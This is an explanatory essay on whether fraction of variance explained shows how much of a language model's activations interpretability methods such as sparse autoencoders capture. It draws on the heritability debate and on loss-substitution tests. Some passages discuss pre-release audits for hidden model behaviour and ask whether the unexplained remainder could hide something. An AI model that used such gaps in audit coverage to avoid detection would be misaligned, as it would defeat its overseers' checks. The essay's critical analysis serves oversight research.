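# Is fraction of variance explained a sound measure of how much of a model we understand?

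## What the score measures and the argument built on it

Fraction of variance explained (FVE) is a score for descriptions of a neural network's internal activity. A researcher records that activity on a body of text, describes it in a simpler form, rebuilds it from the description alone, and reports how much of the original variance the rebuilt version reproduces. The score is R² from statistics, applied to long lists of numbers instead of single measurements. It has become a standard measure in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and papers report methods that explain 65%, 90% or 99% of the variance. But a description that scores 0.9 may not cover nine tenths of what is worth understanding. This matters for safety because developers now search their models' internal activity for signs of hidden or dangerous behaviour before release,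 and they want to know how much the search could have missed.

### Activations and dictionaries

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds the result to the list. The list after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Llama-3.1-70B, from Meta, has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers.

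People want to read these lists because any information about the text that affects the later layers has to pass through them. Reading them one number at a time does not work well, because many single positions respond to a range of seemingly unrelated concepts (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*). The usual remedy rests on two hypotheses that *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out. The first is that a model represents a concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the positions of the list. The second is that a model fits in more concepts than the list has positions by using directions that are almost but not exactly at right angles.

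A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover those directions. It contains a dictionary of them, d₁, d₂ and so on, usually many more than there are numbers in an activation. Given an activation x, the first half of the network, the encoder, multiplies x by a learned table of weights, adds an offset and sets every negative result to zero. This yields one strength, fᵢ, for each dictionary entry. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions in those proportions:

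x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point and x̂ is the reconstruction. Researchers call the dictionary entries features and hope that each stands for one concept.

With so many directions available, an SAE could rebuild every activation by using thousands of them at once, and a sum of thousands of terms is no easier to read than the original list. The training objective therefore has two parts, and training pushes their sum down:

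‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each strength and so pushes most strengths to exactly zero. The constant λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each token, a design known as TopK. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

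### The formula

The variance of a single number is its average squared distance from its mean. For a list of numbers one adds up the variances of all the positions, which comes to the same thing as averaging the squared distance between each activation x and the mean activation x̄. FVE compares the reconstruction error with that spread:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

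The ratio on the right is the unexplained variance, which many papers report instead of the FVE. A perfect reconstruction has no error, so its FVE is 1. One that does no better than always guessing the mean activation has an error equal to the spread, so its FVE is 0.

The score is negative when the error exceeds the variance, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) got a score of about −0.02 from a published dictionary for Qwen3-8B. The dictionary's makers had filtered extreme activations out of its training data, but Delisle and Tan included them when they measured the score.

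Suppose a model's activations consist of two independent numbers, the first with a variance of 9 and the second with a variance of 1, for a total of 10. A description that gives the first number exactly but only the mean for the second has an average squared error of 1, so it scores 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. A description that does the reverse scores 0.1. The formula does not account for how the model uses either number, so the scores would be the same even if the next layer used only the second.

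The variances of 9 and 1 depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a simple network, we can multiply the second number by 3 where one layer produces it and divide it by 3 where the next layer takes it in. Every output stays the same, but the variances become 9 and 9, and the same description's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

The score also doesn't distinguish between choosing the wrong directions and getting their strengths wrong. The sparsity penalty increases with strength, so SAEs systematically underestimate strengths, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues call shrinkage. For activations centred on zero, a reconstruction with the right directions but every strength 30% too low would leave 9% of the variance unexplained. A different dictionary could leave the same 9% unexplained because it lacks a whole family of features.

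Real activations can be far more lopsided than 9 to 1. Language models produce what researchers call massive activations, enormous values at a few positions of the list on a few tokens, and these can put nearly all the variance along one direction. In the middle layers of ten language models, Delisle and Tan found that the direction of greatest spread held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If w is that direction's share, the unexplained variance splits like this:

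total unexplained = w × (share unexplained along the direction) + (1 − w) × (share unexplained everywhere else)

An SAE reconstructs such a strong signal almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and the formula multiplies the error in all other directions by a very small number. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

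One direction accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2, but nearly all of its contribution to the model's predictions can be recovered from each token's position in the sequence. When Delisle and Tan replaced GPT-2's value along this direction with its overall average, the model's prediction loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose from 3.93 to 4.73. When they instead used the average for each token position, regardless of the text, the loss returned to 3.93. Other models differ. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the position averages left the loss at 4.44, compared with 2.58 for the unmodified model.

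### One name, several quantities

The formula above divides total error by total variance. Another common method averages the ratios for individual activations, which can give a very different score. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.9. Dividing the totals gives an unexplained share of 10.9/101, so the score is 0.89. Averaging the two ratios, 0.1 and 0.9, gives a score of 0.50. The score based on totals mostly reflects activations far from the mean. Averaging counts every activation equally, but the ratio becomes erratic for activations close to the mean, where the denominator approaches zero.

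Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, noticed this when his results didn't fit with published ones. He traced the discrepancy to the averaged version, which he found in SAELens and SAEBench, two widely used software packages. In his experiment he sorted the activations of a small model, Pythia-70M, into 4,096 clusters and replaced each activation with its cluster's centre. At one layer the same reconstructions scored 0.80 under one calculation and 0.72 under the other, and at the layer before they scored 0.89 and 0.86. He also found that the two scores were roughly proportional across SAEs at any one layer, so both tend to rank those SAEs in the same order. The ratio between the scores changed from layer to layer, which makes comparisons across layers less reliable. Heimersheim also mentions a version that computes a score for each position in the list and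 averages those scores. In the two-number example it gives the first description 0.5 instead of 0.9, because one position scores 1 and the other 0.

Some papers don't subtract the mean when they compute the denominator. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, defines explained variance as one minus the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation. Averaged over many activations, that denominator exceeds the variance by the squared length of the mean, so the score is higher, and guessing the mean for every token no longer scores 0. If the variance is 10 and the squared length of the mean is 30, guessing the mean leaves an error of 10 out of 40 and scores 0.75, though the guess contains no information about any particular token.

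Researchers rescale activations before applying any formula. Templeton and colleagues multiply all activations by one constant, which does not change the score because the constant cancels. Gao and colleagues divide each activation by its own length, so that every one has length 1. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, whose method describes activations in ordinary sentences. Division by length does not cancel. The description no longer has to recover how long the activation was, and the weighting of tokens changes. Before rescaling, an activation of length 20 with an error of 2 adds 4 to the total squared error, and an activation of length 1 with an error of 0.1 adds 0.01. After rescaling, each adds 0.01.

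Rescaling removes most of the influence of massive activations. Delisle and Tan scored the same OpenAI dictionary for GPT-2 in the original and rescaled units. In the original units, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall unexplained share. In the rescaled units it was 1.03 times, so the headline figure was nearly accurate for the rest of the space.

When activations are rescaled to length 1, their variance equals 1 minus the squared length of their mean. If they all point in roughly the same direction, the mean is long and there is little variance to explain. With a mean of length 0.8, the variance is 0.36, so an average squared error of 0.09 gives an FVE of 0.75. The formula that doesn't subtract the mean would give 0.91 for the same reconstructions, so papers with equally good methods may report different scores.

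### What researchers claim for the score

Papers that report the score mostly claim little for it. Reconstruction error is first of all a training target. It takes little computation, needs no human labels, and can be reduced directly by a training algorithm. Templeton and colleagues call their training loss, which combines reconstruction error with the sparsity penalty, a useful proxy because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features. But they add that it is "only a proxy for what we actually care about", namely interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. The newer method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also uses reconstruction as a proxy. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, nobody can check directly whether a written explanation of an activation is right, so the developers count an explanation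 as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

Researchers also use the score to track progress. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained systems for three Claude models with different amounts of computing power, and plotted their other test results against FVE as a "model-agnostic measure of training progress". The systems began at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8. An outside replication on a Qwen model, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, reports 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75, and attributes the gap to a fivefold difference in training data. Gao and colleagues fitted curves that predict how reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, and found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. But they do not consider it fair to compare errors between dictionaries of different sizes, because a bigger dictionary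 has a looser bottleneck and gets a lower error more easily.

A bolder use of the score treats the unexplained variance as a measure of what remains to be found. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark split this variance into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it cannot. The linear part shrinks as dictionaries grow, and they take it to include features that the dictionary has not yet learned. The nonlinear part appears to stay roughly constant. On this reading, the score is roughly the share of what there is to find that has been found so far, though the same method may never find some of the rest.

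Few authors equate the number with understanding, and several warn against doing so. Gao and colleagues write that "improving reconstruction and sparsity is not the ultimate objective". They point out that an SAE with an infinite dictionary and one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible activation, yet would reveal no structure. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use unexplained variance as a secondary measure. Their main measure is how much the model's predictions worsen when reconstructions replace activations. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) finds that in standard TopK dictionaries, allowing more active features per token, which usually improves reconstruction, tends to make the features harder to interpret.

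Researchers have relied on the number more heavily than these statements suggest. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observe in *SAEBench* that most work on improving SAEs mainly checks whether reconstruction got better at a given sparsity. They trained over 200 SAEs, scored them on eight measures, and found that gains on the usual proxies did not reliably lead to gains on practical tasks. They call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE, which leaves open how much a high score should count for.

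### The argument to be tested

Going from "explains 90% of the variance" to "we understand about 90% of what goes on at this layer" is an inference, though it feels like a change of wording and readers can make it without holding a theory of variance. It needs at least four premises, each of which has some plausibility.

1. A larger share of the variance is a larger share of what the model uses. Later layers multiply and add the numbers they receive, so a direction with a wide spread will move the result more than a direction with a narrow one, provided the later layers give both the same weight. The premise amounts to saying that the weights are near enough to equal, or that they favour the wide directions.

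2. Shares add up, so the rest can be set aside. If 0.9 of the variance lies in the described part and 0.1 outside it, then the described part has its effects whatever the remainder is doing, and someone who knows only the described part knows nine tenths of the story. The variances of independent numbers do add up, as 9 and 1 made 10 above. What the premise needs is that their effects on the model's behaviour add up as well.

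3. The share holds on other text. Every FVE comes from a sample. Delisle and Tan used Wikipedia articles for most of their SAEs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on text resembling what models learn from in the first place. A model in use also meets program code, long conversations and attempts at manipulation. Both the error and the variance in the formula are averages over the sample, so the premise requires their ratio to stay about the same when the sample changes.

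4. What a description reconstructs, people understand. An exact copy of the activation would score 1 and explain nothing, so the premise has to draw its support from the form of the description. A sum of under 300 features is much shorter than a list of thousands of numbers, and if each feature stands for one recognisable concept, a person can read the sum. The formula itself has no term for whether anyone can.

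An audit is an investigation of a model for dangerous or hidden behaviour, and it needs something more:

5. What is left over is too small to hide anything that matters.

Anthropic used its natural-language method in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release, but those audits did not rest on this fifth premise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the explanations to generate hypotheses, which they then tried to corroborate by other means, and they did not offer the FVE as a guarantee that the search was complete. A developer who did offer the FVE as a guarantee would need a strong form of the premise, because auditors search for particular things and the FVE is an average. If all activations lie at the same distance from their mean, a description that misses a tenth of the squared distance on every token scores 0.9, and so does one that is perfect on nine tokens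 out of ten and no better than the mean on the tenth.

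## Share of variance and share of cause: the dispute over heritability

Geneticists have long argued about whether heritability measures how much genes influence a trait. Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait, such as height, that is associated with genetic differences rather than environmental ones. As Bourrat (2022) points out, R. A. Fisher, who introduced this way of dividing variance in 1918, warned in the same paper against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'", because they blur the difference between an individual and a population, but people went on using them. The dispute bears directly on the premise that a larger share of the variance is a larger share of what a model uses. The heights of six kinds of plant are enough to illustrate most of it.

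### How geneticists divide the variance

Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, imagine a field with two genotypes (genetic types) of a plant, g1 and g2, growing at three temperatures, e1, e2 and e3. Each combination has the same number of plants, and nothing else makes a noticeable difference to height. The average heights are:

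| | e1 | e2 | e3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| g2 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Average | 10 | 15 | 20 | 15 |

The total variance, V_P, is the average squared distance of the six heights from 15, which comes to 41.7. To get the genetic variance, V_G, one replaces each height with the average for its genotype, 10 or 20, and finds a variance of 25. The averages for the three temperatures give an environmental variance, V_E, of 16.7. The two parts add up to the total:

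V_P = V_G + V_E

Heritability is H² = V_G / V_P, or 0.60 in this field. FVE is calculated the same way. Suppose a description of the field records only each plant's genotype, and we estimate each plant's height as the average for its genotype. The average squared error is 16.7 and the variance is 41.7, so the description's FVE is 1 − 16.7/41.7 = 0.60.

H² is called broad heritability because it includes every kind of genetic difference. Narrow heritability, h² = V_A / V_P, includes only the additive part of the genetic variance, V_A. Plants and animals typically carry two copies of a gene, and the copies can be different versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives the example of a gene with versions A and a, where aa organisms are 1 unit high and AA organisms are 2 units high. If the copies had additive effects, Aa organisms would be 1.5 units high. If they are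 2 units high, one copy of A has the same effect as two, and some of the genetic variance isn't additive. Breeders care about the difference because a parent passes on only one of its two copies.

The full equation also has terms for genes that alter one another's effects, interaction between genes and environment, and genotypes that are more common in some environments than in others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two-term equation hardly ever holds, though elementary introductions to behavioural genetics routinely present it as adequate.

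Nobody can plant people in a field, so researchers infer human heritability from how closely relatives resemble each other. Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary. If both kinds of twins share their home environment to the same degree, and if effects are additive, then the correlation between identical twins is A + C, where A is the genetic share and C the share of the common environment. For fraternal twins it is A/2 + C. Subtracting and doubling gives A:

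A = 2 × (correlation of identical twins − correlation of fraternal twins)

If the correlation for height is 0.95 between identical twins and 0.55 between fraternal twins, the genetic share of the variance is 0.8, the share from common environment is 0.15, and everything else makes up the remaining 0.05. The rule behind this calculation is named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer, who rejected it because it ignores genetic variance that isn't additive.

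### Lewontin's argument

In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that because IQ scores have a heritability of about 0.8, environmental differences could not account for the gap between the average scores of Black and white Americans. *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal, 2005) recounts that people also took high heritability to mean that spending more on education would do little for low-scoring groups. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin replied that such inferences fail no matter how accurately heritability is measured.

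Lewontin starts by distinguishing the question of which cause produced an outcome from the question of how much each cause contributed. A doctor may ask whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from the usual mixture of small genetic and environmental influences, and evidence can favour one explanation over the other. But a man's height cannot be divided into a part due to his genes and a part due to his environment, because all of it depends on both. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one man only prepares the mortar and the other lays all the bricks, we cannot work out who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick, because causes that act jointly in this way have no separate shares in a single outcome.

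Researchers got round the difficulty by asking about something else, namely how far an individual departs from the population average:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Y is the individual's height, m is the population average, G is the average for that genotype and E is the average for that environment. GE is the effect of a particular combination of genotype and environment that the two departures from the mean, G − m and E − m, don't account for, and e is leftover individual variation. In the field above, GE and e are zero. A g2 plant at e3 is 25 units high, which is 10 above average, and the equation assigns 5 of the 10 to genotype and 5 to temperature. A g1 plant at e3 has exactly average height, with −5 from genotype and +5 from temperature. Both calculations divide up the plant's deviation from the average, not its height. If every plant were 100 units taller, the departures would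 be the same and heritability would still be 0.60. Lewontin thought people had replaced the trait with its deviation from the mean "almost without noticing it".

Every term in the equation is a height, including the ones named after genes and environment. The genetic term can therefore be small either because genetic differences have little effect on the trait or because the population contains few of them. If the farmer plants only g1, the genetic variance is zero, although a g2 plant in any of those spots would still grow 10 units taller. Similarly, Oftedal argues that high heritability may mean either that the trait is insensitive to the environment or that everyone in the study lived in similar conditions. To find out which, someone would have to measure the environment on its own scale, such as degrees, and work out how height depends on it. Lewontin calls the equation tautological without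 that information, because the definitions of GE and e make the two sides equal whatever the heights are.

High heritability therefore doesn't show that a trait is hard to change. If all the plants grow at e2, their heights are 10 and 20, all the variance is genetic, and heritability is 1. Changing the temperature to e3 still adds 5 units to every plant. Lewontin's example is the inborn errors of metabolism, genetic disorders that leave the body unable to process some substance. Their heritability is 1, but they can be treated. A special diet, for example, prevents most of the harm from phenylketonuria.

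A genetic share of variance can come from how other people behave. In Lewontin's example, a gene affects metabolism, which affects skin colour, which leads to discrimination in hiring and so to low income. All of this would count in the equation as heritability of economic success.

Few people on either side dispute these points about the arithmetic. The two sides agree that a share of a population's variance is not a share of an individual's trait, but they disagree about whether the share of variance has any causal meaning.

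### A case where the causal reading is right

Lewontin allows one exception, for additive effects, where the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. In that case, the analysis of variance does describe how causes produce the trait. The field of plants meets this condition, because g2 plants are 10 units taller than g1 plants at all three temperatures.

Suppose we give every plant genotype g1 and leave it where it is. The heights become 5, 10 and 15, with a variance of 16.7. If we give every plant g2 instead, the heights become 15, 20 and 25, and the variance is again 16.7. Either way, the variance falls from 41.7 by 25, or 60%, which equals the heritability. Jensen had explained environmental variance as the variance that would remain without genetic differences. Lewontin called this an error, and it is wrong as a general definition, but it is correct for the plants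 in this field.

Lu and Bourrat use this result to define heritability causally, as the proportion by which a trait's variance would fall if someone eliminated the genetic differences and changed nothing else. This definition requires genotype and environment to be independent and their effects to be additive. If the effects aren't additive, turning all plants into g1 can leave a different variance than turning them all into g2, so no single percentage is right.

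Lu and Bourrat also consider a case where genotype and temperature are not independent, with 100 plants spread unevenly over the same six combinations. The usual formula now gives a heritability of 58.1%. If temperature affects which genotype a plant has, or if some outside factor affects both, eliminating the genetic differences removes 57.8% of the variance. If genotype affects where a plant grows, making every plant g1 removes 58.6%, and making every plant g2 removes 57.8%. These discrepancies are tiny, so a slight dependence between genotype and temperature need not ruin the estimate. But nobody could pick the right figure from the plants' heights without knowing why the plants are unevenly spread.

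Even when both conditions hold, the 60% describes only the variance in height. Making every plant g1 has the same effect on the spread of heights as making every plant g2, but the average height is 10 in the all-g1 field and 20 in the all-g2 field. A farmer would want to know about that difference, but heritability doesn't measure it.

### Forces, heights and baselines

In some sciences, a single outcome can be divided among its causes. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, discusses a comparison that the philosopher Elliott Sober made in 1988 between a particle and a corn plant. Gravity and an electric force would each accelerate the particle on their own, and when both act the accelerations add up, so we can say how much of the total each force supplied. The corn plant would have no height without genes and none without an environment, so its height isn't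 the sum of what each would produce alone. Sober concluded that sciences differ in how they apportion causal responsibility. Mechanics can do it for one particle, but biologists studying the plant have to ask which factor's variation makes more difference across a population.

Northcott thinks a single definition covers both cases. The strength of a cause is

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where E is now the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is some alternative level, and W stands for background conditions, which stay the same. For gravity the obvious alternative is no gravity. For a corn plant 145 cm high, one can compare its actual genes with no genes at all, and then their strength is 145 cm. Comparing its environment with interstellar space gives 145 cm too. This accounts for the sense that both are indispensable and that neither can claim a larger part. With more ordinary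 alternatives the two come apart. In the example, the plant's fertiliser added 45 cm compared with the average of two other brands, and its genetic strain added 7.5 cm compared with the average of two other strains.

A cause therefore has no strength until someone specifies the alternative. This is the main objection to variance shares in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott 2008), where ANOVA means analysis of variance. Suppose a farmer grows three breeds of plant with three fertilisers, in equal numbers. Average height runs from 45 to 55 units across the breeds and from 20 to 80 across the fertilisers, with no interaction between the two. Fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variance. The farmer can afford only one of two equally priced improvements. She can use the best fertiliser on 40% of the plants instead of a third, with the rest divided equally between the other two, or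 she can switch every plant to the best breed. The fertiliser change would add 3 units to the average height, and the breed change would add 5.

If she could afford either to use the best fertiliser on half the plants or to raise the best breed's share to two thirds, the fertiliser would add 7.5 units and the breed 2.5. The 97% is the same in both cases, so she can't use it to work out which one she is in. A description of this field that recorded fertiliser and left out breed would have an FVE of 0.97, even though breed is what she ought to change in the first case.

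Northcott extends the criticism to other ratios of variances, naming r² and heritability. FVE is also such a ratio. One could reply that heritability was never meant for advising farmers on what to buy, and several of its defenders argue roughly this.

### What the defenders hold on to

In *Heritability and Causality* (1993), Sesardic calls the methodological difficulties "greatly exaggerated". Oftedal finds four replies to Lewontin in Sesardic's work: an analysis of one population in its actual conditions is still a causal analysis; its results extend to similar conditions even without additivity; additivity is less rare than Lewontin supposes; and heritability is useful in several kinds of research. Oftedal accepts the first, since a causal claim requires only that a difference in one thing makes a difference to another in some context. The second is weaker, because it is hard to judge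 which environments count as similar for complex human traits. On additivity, Sesardic mostly cites people who had failed to find interactions or had assumed there were none.

Oftedal explains part of the disagreement with the example of someone who presses a key to move a cursor. The keypress triggers the movement. The wiring and software also cause it, but we usually treat them as background. In heritability analysis, researchers look for triggers and take the background as fixed. Lewontin wanted to know about the background and what happens when it changes.

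Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, tries to show that singling out the trigger, when the background is just as necessary, reflects more than our interests. As Lu and Bourrat summarise it, the proposal is to separate causes that actually vary, and so produce actual variation in the outcome, from causes that would do so if they varied. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, but in most rooms only the striking varies. On this view, heritability is correctly zero in a field planted entirely with g1, because genotype produces none of the differences in height there.

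Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, adds that if we threw out every causal claim that might fail in another population, we would lose most causal claims in biology and the social sciences. Omri Tal had made this point earlier, in passing. Tal also relates heritability to individuals in terms of probability, in that some genes make a person's trait more likely to lie above or below the average. Christopher Pearson's *Is heritability explanatorily useful?* (2007) goes further and defends, under certain conditions, the use of heritability in genetic explanations of an individual's trait.

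Egeland (2023) offers the most modest defence in *Heritability and Etiology*, arguing only that a heritability above zero makes it more probable that genetic differences cause some of the differences in a trait. Causes typically go together with their effects, changing the cause changes the effect, and the effect would have been different if the cause had been. Heritability shows the first directly. Egeland derives the other two from the equation V_P = V_G + V_E, in which a change to V_G alone changes V_P. That step is weak, because the equation holds by definition when there is no interaction or covariation, and an identity can't show what would happen if somebody changed the genes.

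Egeland gives five replies to the objection that heritability describes only one population. Whether an estimate holds elsewhere is an empirical question, and some estimates do seem to, such as the high values for general intelligence in several countries. A causal claim can be true in one population even if it is false in another. Medical researchers don't need to study sugar under every possible condition before concluding that it causes diabetes. We can also know a cause without knowing its mechanism, as we know that a third copy of chromosome 21 lowers IQ without fully knowing how.

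These replies rebut the charge that heritability has no causal content, but they do much less to justify a causal reading of its size. Egeland's conclusion would be the same for a heritability of 0.2 as for one of 0.9, so it leaves open how large the causal contribution is. Inferring nine tenths of the influence from an FVE of 0.9 requires the proportion itself to be causal. Of the defences discussed here, only Lu and Bourrat's supports that reading, and only under conditions that anyone using the measure has to check.

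Defenders of heritability also concede that it doesn't reveal mechanisms, as Lu and Bourrat do in answering the charge of tautology. They follow the philosopher James Tabery, who distinguishes research into the causes of variation in a population from research into how causes produce a trait. The concession is a small problem for geneticists but would be a large one for interpretability researchers, who are trying to find out how a network produces its outputs. Their work belongs with the second kind of research, for which even heritability's defenders don't recommend a share of variance.

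Lewontin himself grants heritability a use in predicting how a population responds to selection. If a breeder picks parents that exceed the population average by S, their offspring will on average exceed it by

R = h² × S

With a narrow heritability of 0.4, parents that are 10 units taller than average have offspring that are 4 units taller. The other 6 units came from things the parents don't reliably pass on, such as good soil or a lucky combination of gene versions. Lewontin also allowed that researchers can sometimes use the analysis to reconstruct how selection acted on a species in the past. Both uses require the additive part of the variance, so broad heritability isn't enough. He considered both uses academic for human beings, and advised his colleagues to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". h² is useful to a breeder because she can put it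 into a formula to predict a trait in the next generation, then check the prediction against the offspring.

### From plants to activations

An activation is easier to divide than the height of a plant because it is exactly the sum of its reconstruction and the reconstruction error. Like the wall built by two bricklayers or the acceleration of Sober's particle, it has parts that add up, so we can say how much of it a given direction supplies. The problem of dividing credit among joint causes arises when later layers combine these parts to produce an output.

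FVE is one step further from causes than heritability is. Genes and temperature produce height, and heritability divides the variance of height. FVE divides the variance of the activation, which is an input to the rest of the network, and the model's output doesn't appear in the formula. Lu and Bourrat's result has a counterpart for FVE. If we held the reconstruction constant on every token and left the error as it was, the variance of the activations would fall by a fraction equal to the FVE, provided that the reconstruction and the error are uncorrelated. But this follows from the two adding up to the activation, and we can't infer from it how much the model's outputs would change.

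Other parts of Lewontin's argument apply with little change. FVE measures departures from a mean, and a dictionary can supply that mean through its fixed starting point without anyone knowing what the model uses it for. The model may hardly use a direction with a small share of the variance, or it may use the direction heavily even though it varied little in the sample. The network's weights are like the genotype in an all-g1 field. They determine what every activation does, but they are the same for every token, so none of the variance is attributed to them. We also can't tell from a high share how the outputs would change if someone pushed the activation along one of the described directions.

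The analogy fails in one respect, because researchers can run experiments on networks that they cannot run on people. Lewontin held that nobody can measure how a human genotype would turn out across a range of environments, because nobody can raise the same genotype repeatedly in different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment in which a tall student and a short one are cloned and each clone is raised in the other's environment, to see whether height follows the genes or the surroundings. Researchers routinely do something similar with a network by copying the model, running it twice on the same text, and changing one part of an activation in the second run. Northcott admits that we can never directly observe the second term in his formula, the effect under the alternative, in biology, and that the formula serves as an ideal for choosing the best available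 data. In a network we can observe both terms. Because the researcher sets the value, they don't need the assumptions of twin studies or have to guess why some causes occur together.

Geneticists who study people can defend using shares of variance because they often have nothing better. Interpretability researchers don't have this defense, because they can run experiments, but those experiments still need a baseline. Delisle and Tan's test on GPT-2 shows that the choice of baseline matters. By Northcott's formula, the model's widest direction is a strong cause of its predictions when the baseline is the direction's overall average, but has no measurable strength when the baseline is the average for each token position, even though its share of the variance is the same in both cases.

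## How much the unexplained part matters to the model

Suppose the later layers in the two-number example use only the second number, which has a variance of 1. Then the description that scores 0.9 is useless for predicting what the model will do, while the one that scores 0.1 contains everything the later layers use.

Lewontin's argument allows for such cases but doesn't show that any real network is one. Researchers can check by removing the unexplained part of an activation while the model runs and measuring how much worse its predictions get. Language models are less extreme than the example, but two dictionaries that explain very different fractions of the variance can still worsen the predictions by the same amount.

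### Running the model on reconstructions

Researchers feed the model some text, replace every token's activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and run the remaining layers as usual. They then compare the model's loss with and without the substitution. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. If the loss rises by 0.1, the probability of that token has typically fallen by about 10%.

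It is hard to say whether a given rise is large, so many papers convert it into a fraction called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_ablated − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when it runs on reconstructions, and L_ablated is its loss when researchers wipe out the activations. The score is 1 if the reconstructions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than wiping out the activations. *ProtSAE* (2025), which applies SAEs to models of proteins, gives the common version of the formula, in which wiping out an activation means setting all its numbers to zero.

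Neuronpedia, a catalogue of SAE features, lists a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 features (*gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*). The model's loss is 2.94 normally, 3.05 when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the activations, and 12.44 when the activations are wiped out. Loss recovered is therefore 1 − 0.11/9.50, or 0.99. The dictionary explains only 75% of the variance, so the unexplained quarter seems to matter little to the model.

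The baseline accounts for much of that impression. A loss of 12.44 is about what a model would get by giving each of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. A much worse dictionary that raised the loss by 2, which would typically make the right token about seven times less probable, would still score 0.79.

*How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* uses a gentler baseline, replacing every activation with the mean activation, so that the later layers receive something closer to their usual input. If that raised the loss by 4 instead of 9.5, the bad dictionary would score 0.50, although its effect on the model would be the same. Northcott's point about baselines applies here too, so a figure for loss recovered is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the losses used to calculate it.

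### High scores and damaged predictions

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues reported a substitution test on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. With zeros as the baseline, the dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss. They thought this baseline was too easy to beat, so they also compared GPT-4 running on reconstructions with a newly trained model, and found that training one to the same loss would take 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

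Both figures describe the same rise in loss. They seem so different because a model's loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training, so a small rise can be equivalent to removing much of the training. The comparison is old and covers one dictionary at one layer, but few people told that a description captured 98% of GPT-4's performance would guess that the rise in loss was equivalent to removing nine tenths of the training.

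In a more recent test, Delisle and Tan ran Qwen-2.5-7B on the reconstructions that explained 99.96% of the variance, and the loss rose by 0.115. Neuronpedia lists almost exactly the same rise for the Gemma dictionary, which explained 75%. The models and texts differ, so the match is partly luck, but nobody could have predicted it from FVE scores of 0.9996 and 0.75. Across the models they tested this way, the rise was between 0.08 and 0.24.

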